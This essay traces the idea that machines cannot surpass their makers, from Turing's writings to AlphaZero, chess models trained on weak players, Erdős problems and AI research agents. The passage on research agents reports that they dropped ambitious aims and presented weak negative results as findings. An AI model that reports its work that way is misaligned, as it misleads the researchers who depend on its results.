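Turing suggested that speed alone might refute the claim that a machine cannot play better chess than its programmer, since a machine might look one move deeper than a man could in the same time. Such a machine would play better only because it calculated more, not because it judged positions better. But Turing also thought that a programmer could have the machine try different values for the pieces and keep whichever gave the best results, which is close to what Ashby had proposed the year before and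 what Samuel later did with checkers. Turing asked who should get the credit if a machine found new and interesting combinations this way. He imagined a Defence Minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor deserves credit for the shield.

### What readers could have seen

Much of this was out of reach for decades.

| Text | First audience | First printed |
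|---|---|---|
| Lecture of February 1947 | London Mathematical Society | 1986 |
| "Intelligent Machinery" (1948) | National Physical Laboratory | 1968 |
| Remarks of June 1949 | Readers of The Times | 1949 |
| "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | Readers of the journal Mind | 1950 |
| "Can Digital Computers Think?" (May 1951) | BBC listeners | 1999 |
| "A Heretical Theory" (about 1951) | BBC listeners | Probably 1959, certainly by 1996 |
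| Discussion of January 1952 | BBC listeners | 1999 |
| Chess essay | Readers of *Faster Than Thought* | 1953 |

Gonçalves (2020) points out in *Machines will think* that this uneven supply of sources has affected how later scholars read Turing. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, reports on his website, *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that nobody is known to have kept a recording of the broadcasts of May 1951 and January 1952, though the scripts survive.

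It is unclear whether "A Heretical Theory" was in print by 1961. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, in a series for documents that were "otherwise not readily available", with a note that the text was reprinted by permission but no mention of an earlier printing. The most likely earlier printing is in the biography by Turing's mother, Sara Turing's *Alan M. Turing*. The Cambridge firm of Heffer first published the book in 1959, and the reviews and cuttings in the Turing Archive's *AMT/A/32* begin on 28 November of that year. The 2012 centenary edition has one chapter on his broadcasts and intelligent machinery and another on computing machinery. If the 1959 edition included the talk, a reader in 1961 could have found the sentence about our feeble powers, but only there.

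Copeland printed the talk again in 1999, with a few words that the 1996 text lacks. In this version, Turing reassures intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs that they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say".

In 1955, a well-read person could have read the interview in The Times, the 1950 paper and the chess essay. By 1961, they could also have found the 1950 paper in *The World of Mathematics*, a popular 1956 anthology edited by James Newman, who wrote *Gödel's Proof* with Ernest Nagel.

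### How he could be read the other way

Turing's boldest statements were out of print, but that only partly explains why people read him as setting a limit on machines. He answered both Lovelace's objection and the mathematical objection in his 1950 paper, and in his chess essay he rejected, almost word for word, the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker. Both works were in print by 1953. James Newman had edited Turing's reply to the mathematical objection two years before he and Nagel used the same objection. Lucas discussed the 1950 paper and argued against it. Newman and Lucas would have learned nothing new about Turing's position from reading more of his work.

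People who think the results of 1931 and 1936 show a limit on machines did not need Turing to agree, because a theorem does not depend on the opinions of the person who proved it. They could say that he failed to see what followed from his own work. This is the better explanation for the argument from computability, and it also accounts for Post, who did not rely on Turing's results.

The tone of the 1950 paper matters more for the imitation game. Turing admitted that some of his remarks were not arguments, wrote "hope" where he might have written "expect", and discussed a test in which the best a machine can do is pass for a person. Someone who knew only that paper could reasonably conclude that he was aiming at equality with people. The 1951 talks would have corrected that impression. But aiming at equality does not imply that machines can go no further, so even this reader would have had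 to add the limit himself.

Contemporaries who responded to Turing by name, including Trethowan and Mays, generally complained that he claimed too much for machines. Gonçalves also cites Claude Shannon, who referred to the 1950 paper in a 1953 article and found Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic". The only clear case from the period of someone counting Turing among the deniers is the 1946 American newspaper clipping, which attributed Hartree's words to him. There is no record of anyone in the 1950s claiming that Turing believed a machine could not exceed its maker.

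### How seriously he meant it

Historians agree that Turing believed machines could be intelligent. They disagree about how to interpret his jokes, especially the end of "A Heretical Theory".

Copeland calls the 1948 report effectively the first manifesto of artificial intelligence, but he describes the idea of machines taking control as "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people's fear of machines, though she grants that his humour had "a serious edge".

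Hodges gives a more mixed portrait in his 1983 biography. He repeats Jefferson's description of Turing as "a sort of scientific Shelley", after the radical Romantic poet, but says that an English sense of humour muted Turing's Shelley-like qualities. He also likens Turing to Frankenstein, seeing in him "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". Gonçalves objects that Turing thought about the consequences of his machines and wanted someone to educate them, whereas Frankenstein abandoned his creature. He adds that Turing hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which Turing expected to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

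Gonçalves's own reading is that Turing was writing satire with a serious point. In this reading, Turing was satirizing intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power, and he hoped that learning machines would do these intellectuals' work and so spread power more widely. Gonçalves supports this by showing that Turing made the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951.

Turing repeated his claims about the abilities of machines, which is good evidence that he meant them. He compared machines with rival species in a 1948 report for government scientists and again on the radio in 1951, giving reasons each time. His jokes do not weaken this evidence. Robin Gandy, a student and close friend, remembered Turing reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", but also said that he wrote it to persuade people to take intelligent machines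 seriously.

The evidence that Turing wanted machines to redistribute power is thinner. It consists mainly of his 1947 remarks about masters and his later digs at intellectuals, and he could have been teasing his colleagues without having a plan for society. Gonçalves also takes one quotation out of context. He presents Turing's phrase "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams" as a comment on a list of abilities that includes falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream, but in the 1950 paper the phrase comes two pages later and refers to machines that modify their own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively.

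Gonçalves concluded in 2020 that Turing considered machines taking control "not a certain event but indeed a true possibility". That fits the wording of both 1951 talks. Copeland's phrase does not really contradict it, since Turing could have taken a scenario seriously in 1951 even if it looked like a comic strip to a reader in 2004.

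## What later machines show

Turing and Ashby argued mostly about machines that nobody had yet built, and Samuel's checkers program was a single case. Desk calculators had already exceeded their makers in the weakest sense. Later machines provide much better evidence on the other two senses, outplaying the maker and originating something.

### AlphaZero

In 2017 the London company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study, whereas the company's earlier program AlphaGo had started from records of human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, Go was so subtle that no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked.

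AlphaZero uses a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, to estimate how promising each move in a position is and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to decide which lines of play to search, and the search usually finds a better move than the network's estimates alone would. Training then adjusts the numbers to bring later estimates closer to the moves the search selected and to the results of the games. Samuel had used search to correct a program's estimates, and Ashby had proposed using game results.

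AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, and drew the rest. Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and refined over many years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000. Critics complained that the settings had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games, winning 155 and losing 6.

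AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining one position for every 875 that Stockfish examined, so it must have judged positions better or chosen better ones to examine. But it did far more arithmetic on each position, so it had an advantage in calculation if one counts arithmetic instead of positions. Nobody has run Ashby's test on AlphaZero and its designers. But Stockfish already played much better than any human, using the best rules people had managed to write down, so AlphaZero's designers had no better rules to give it.

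A defender of the old belief can answer that board games are a special case. The rules determine who has won, so a machine can correct itself millions of times without human judgment. Most human skills have no such clear test of success, and a machine usually has to learn them from examples of what people do. This might suggest that a machine trained only to copy people could never do better than they do.

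### Learning from weaker players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. They took records of about a billion games played on the website Lichess in the first ten months of 2023 and kept only those by players below a certain rating. They then trained a neural network to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time, so it learned only which moves players of that strength tend to make. The network never received the rules of chess or a view of the board, and its training did not reward winning.

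Researchers trained three models on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. The first two models both reached a rating of about 1,500, but the third did not exceed the players it had learned from. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,500 should take about 95 per cent of the points against an opponent rated 1,000, and about 76 per cent against one rated 1,300.

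The successful models did well only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a model selects from the moves it predicts. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as the players would have. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move.

To see why this helps, suppose that five players each find the right move 60 per cent of the time, that there is only one tempting wrong move, and that their mistakes are independent. Copying one of them at random gives the right move 60 per cent of the time. Taking a vote gives the right move whenever three or more of them find it:

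10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

The majority is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time, and with 101 such players it would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A model at a temperature near zero resembles the majority vote, while a model at a temperature of 1 resembles the random copy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model at a temperature of 1 can never do better on average than the best of its sources.

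The comparison with a vote is loose, because most chess positions after about the sixteenth move occur only once in the records. The model has to treat similar positions alike, in effect counting many players' votes on a position that only one of them faced. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This unevenness fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes.

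### When a vote fails

For voting to work, the voters must do better than chance and their errors must not be correlated, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). If the five players in the example always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each player alone.

Zhang and colleagues think this is why their third model failed. The moves in its training games varied less than those in weaker players' games, so there may have been fewer independent errors to cancel out. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but unproven. Later games support the finding that the third model failed. *CHSM8* (2026) reports 200 games between it and a newer model with an estimated rating of 1,837. The newer model won 163, drew 30 and lost 7, which would put the older one at about 1,470 if the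 two rating scales are comparable.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but no vote could identify which one. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that the best way to weight the models in a group depends more on how much their errors differ than on how good each model is.

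A model can outperform much weaker sources than those in the chess example if their errors scatter widely. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a world of fictional people and places and 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On any question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the rest were spread over many wrong ones.

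Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a model can surpass its sources without a vote. If lawyers write mostly about law and doctors mostly about medicine, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it and so cover a wider range than any of them. It can also combine facts from different sources. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on the writing of both can infer where the company's founder was born, although neither expert could.

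None of this requires the machine to discover anything. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a similar chess network followed the rules in unfamiliar settings but struggled where it needed a new strategy or a long plan.

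As a test of whether a machine can outplay its maker, however, the experiment is in one respect better than AlphaZero, because the model wrote its moves without any separate search, while the players could look ahead as far as they liked. The model may still have done some calculation internally, since researchers have found signs of learned look-ahead in another chess network. The players had also taught the model but not programmed it. But if a machine's play only reflected what people put into it, a machine that had seen only weak play should have played weakly.

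A model's play can also understate what it has learned. Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating, including their blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating a beginner but finds the best move when imitating a strong player. Its internal numbers represented threats and other board features almost equally well in both cases. Retraining only its last layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Maia-2 had learned from strong players too, so it did not surpass its sources.

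### Problems nobody had solved

Testing whether a machine can originate anything requires a question whose answer no person knows, and mathematics has many. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or passed on more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected on a website.

Early claims about these problems showed how easily a test can go wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found existing papers that Bloom had not known about, which was useful, but the solutions were already in those papers and the model had not originated them.

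Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a more careful test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from a list of 652 open ones, and the team turned them into 68 statements. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Each model had one attempt per statement, 72 hours of working time, a budget of $300 and no human help. It could consult an offline library of mathematics papers but not the internet.

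Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the 68 statements, and the other four settled none. One of Astra's results concerned networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that two colours are nearly enough to colour their points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that some infinite networks of this kind would need infinitely many colours, however strictly one defined "almost". Astra proved that under a strict enough definition, three colours are always enough. Its other result was a proof about the prime factors of sums.

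In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more problems, including one from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also qualifies, and its largest number is smaller than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

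The computer search of 1966 stayed within Lovelace's limit, because its programmers knew the method and lacked only the answer. The people who ran Astra gave it a statement and some tools, but nobody knew a method that would settle the statement. In the two cases described here, the answer contradicted what Erdős had expected. If originating means producing something that was not in the instructions, Astra originated something.

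It is harder to say how new the ideas were. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everybody had missed, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. They add that the test measures only the ability to solve problems, while Erdős was admired as much for finding them.

The success rate was low. The attempts that produced the five solutions, together with those that failed, cost more than $220,000 in computing. But the test may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

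According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released together that month. Those solutions came from outside the controlled test, so they do not give a success rate, but they make it hard to dismiss the first two as luck.

### A disputed discovery

On 23 September 2026 the company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given the model "only high-level direction".

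Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 copies of the model working as agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Nobody yet knows what this genetic system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

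A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively in that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its work with the model. Claude may therefore have learned of the pattern from them, which Anthropic denies.

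If Claude drew on the Copenhagen work, it passed on someone else's discovery. Otherwise, it found the pattern independently, as two scientists sometimes do, and its work was no less original for coming second. An outsider would need to know what the model had learned from and what the agents did to tell which happened, and neither side's statement can establish that. The Erdős test avoids this difficulty because Bloom fixed the list of open problems in advance, and the models' training data ended before anyone had solved them.

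### Research without an answer key

Unlike an Erdős problem, most research has no exact statement and no proof that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

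The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality and the other 2, so originality was not the main weakness. The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. In both projects, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design.

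The graders knew that machines had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or its software. But GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on the Erdős problems, while its successor, Astra, scored above zero, so the result may not hold for newer models.

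### What people still supply

The most defensible form of the old view is that machines still depend on people for what they learn from, for their goals and for the final judgement of their work. The cases in this section differ in how far they depend on people:

| Case | What the machine learned from | Who set the task | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Its designers | The rules of the game |
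| *Transcendence* chess models | Games by weaker players | The researchers | Games against Stockfish |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | Human writing, among other material | Erdős and others posed the problems, and Bloom chose them | Lean, then mathematicians |
| Claude's enzyme search | Human writing, then a DNA database | Anthropic's biologists | Biologists, who have not settled it |
| The research agents | Human writing, among other material | The original authors | The original authors |

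Only AlphaZero learned without human examples, and its makers still supplied the rules that defined winning. Mathematicians don't have to trust the machine's proof because Lean checks it, but SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

This view is well supported at present, but it is much weaker than the belief it replaces. A machine can depend on people without being limited to their ability, just as a pupil who needed a teacher, textbooks and an examiner may still become the better mathematician. The view is also no longer about the maker, because a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, most of whom had no part in designing it. The engineers who built Astra need not have known anything about sets with distinct totals.

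Evidence could still count against each part of the belief. To challenge the part about learning, a machine would have to do in a field without fixed rules what AlphaZero did in chess, reaching expert level through its own experiments and with little human writing to start from. To challenge the part about goals, it would have to pose questions that nobody had asked and that experts later found fruitful. One could test this by mixing its questions with mathematicians' questions, hiding who wrote each one, and checking after some years which had led to good work.

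To exceed human judgement, a machine would have to predict better than human referees which results experts will still value years later. That standard may be lower than it sounds. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a conference sent the same papers to two committees, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.
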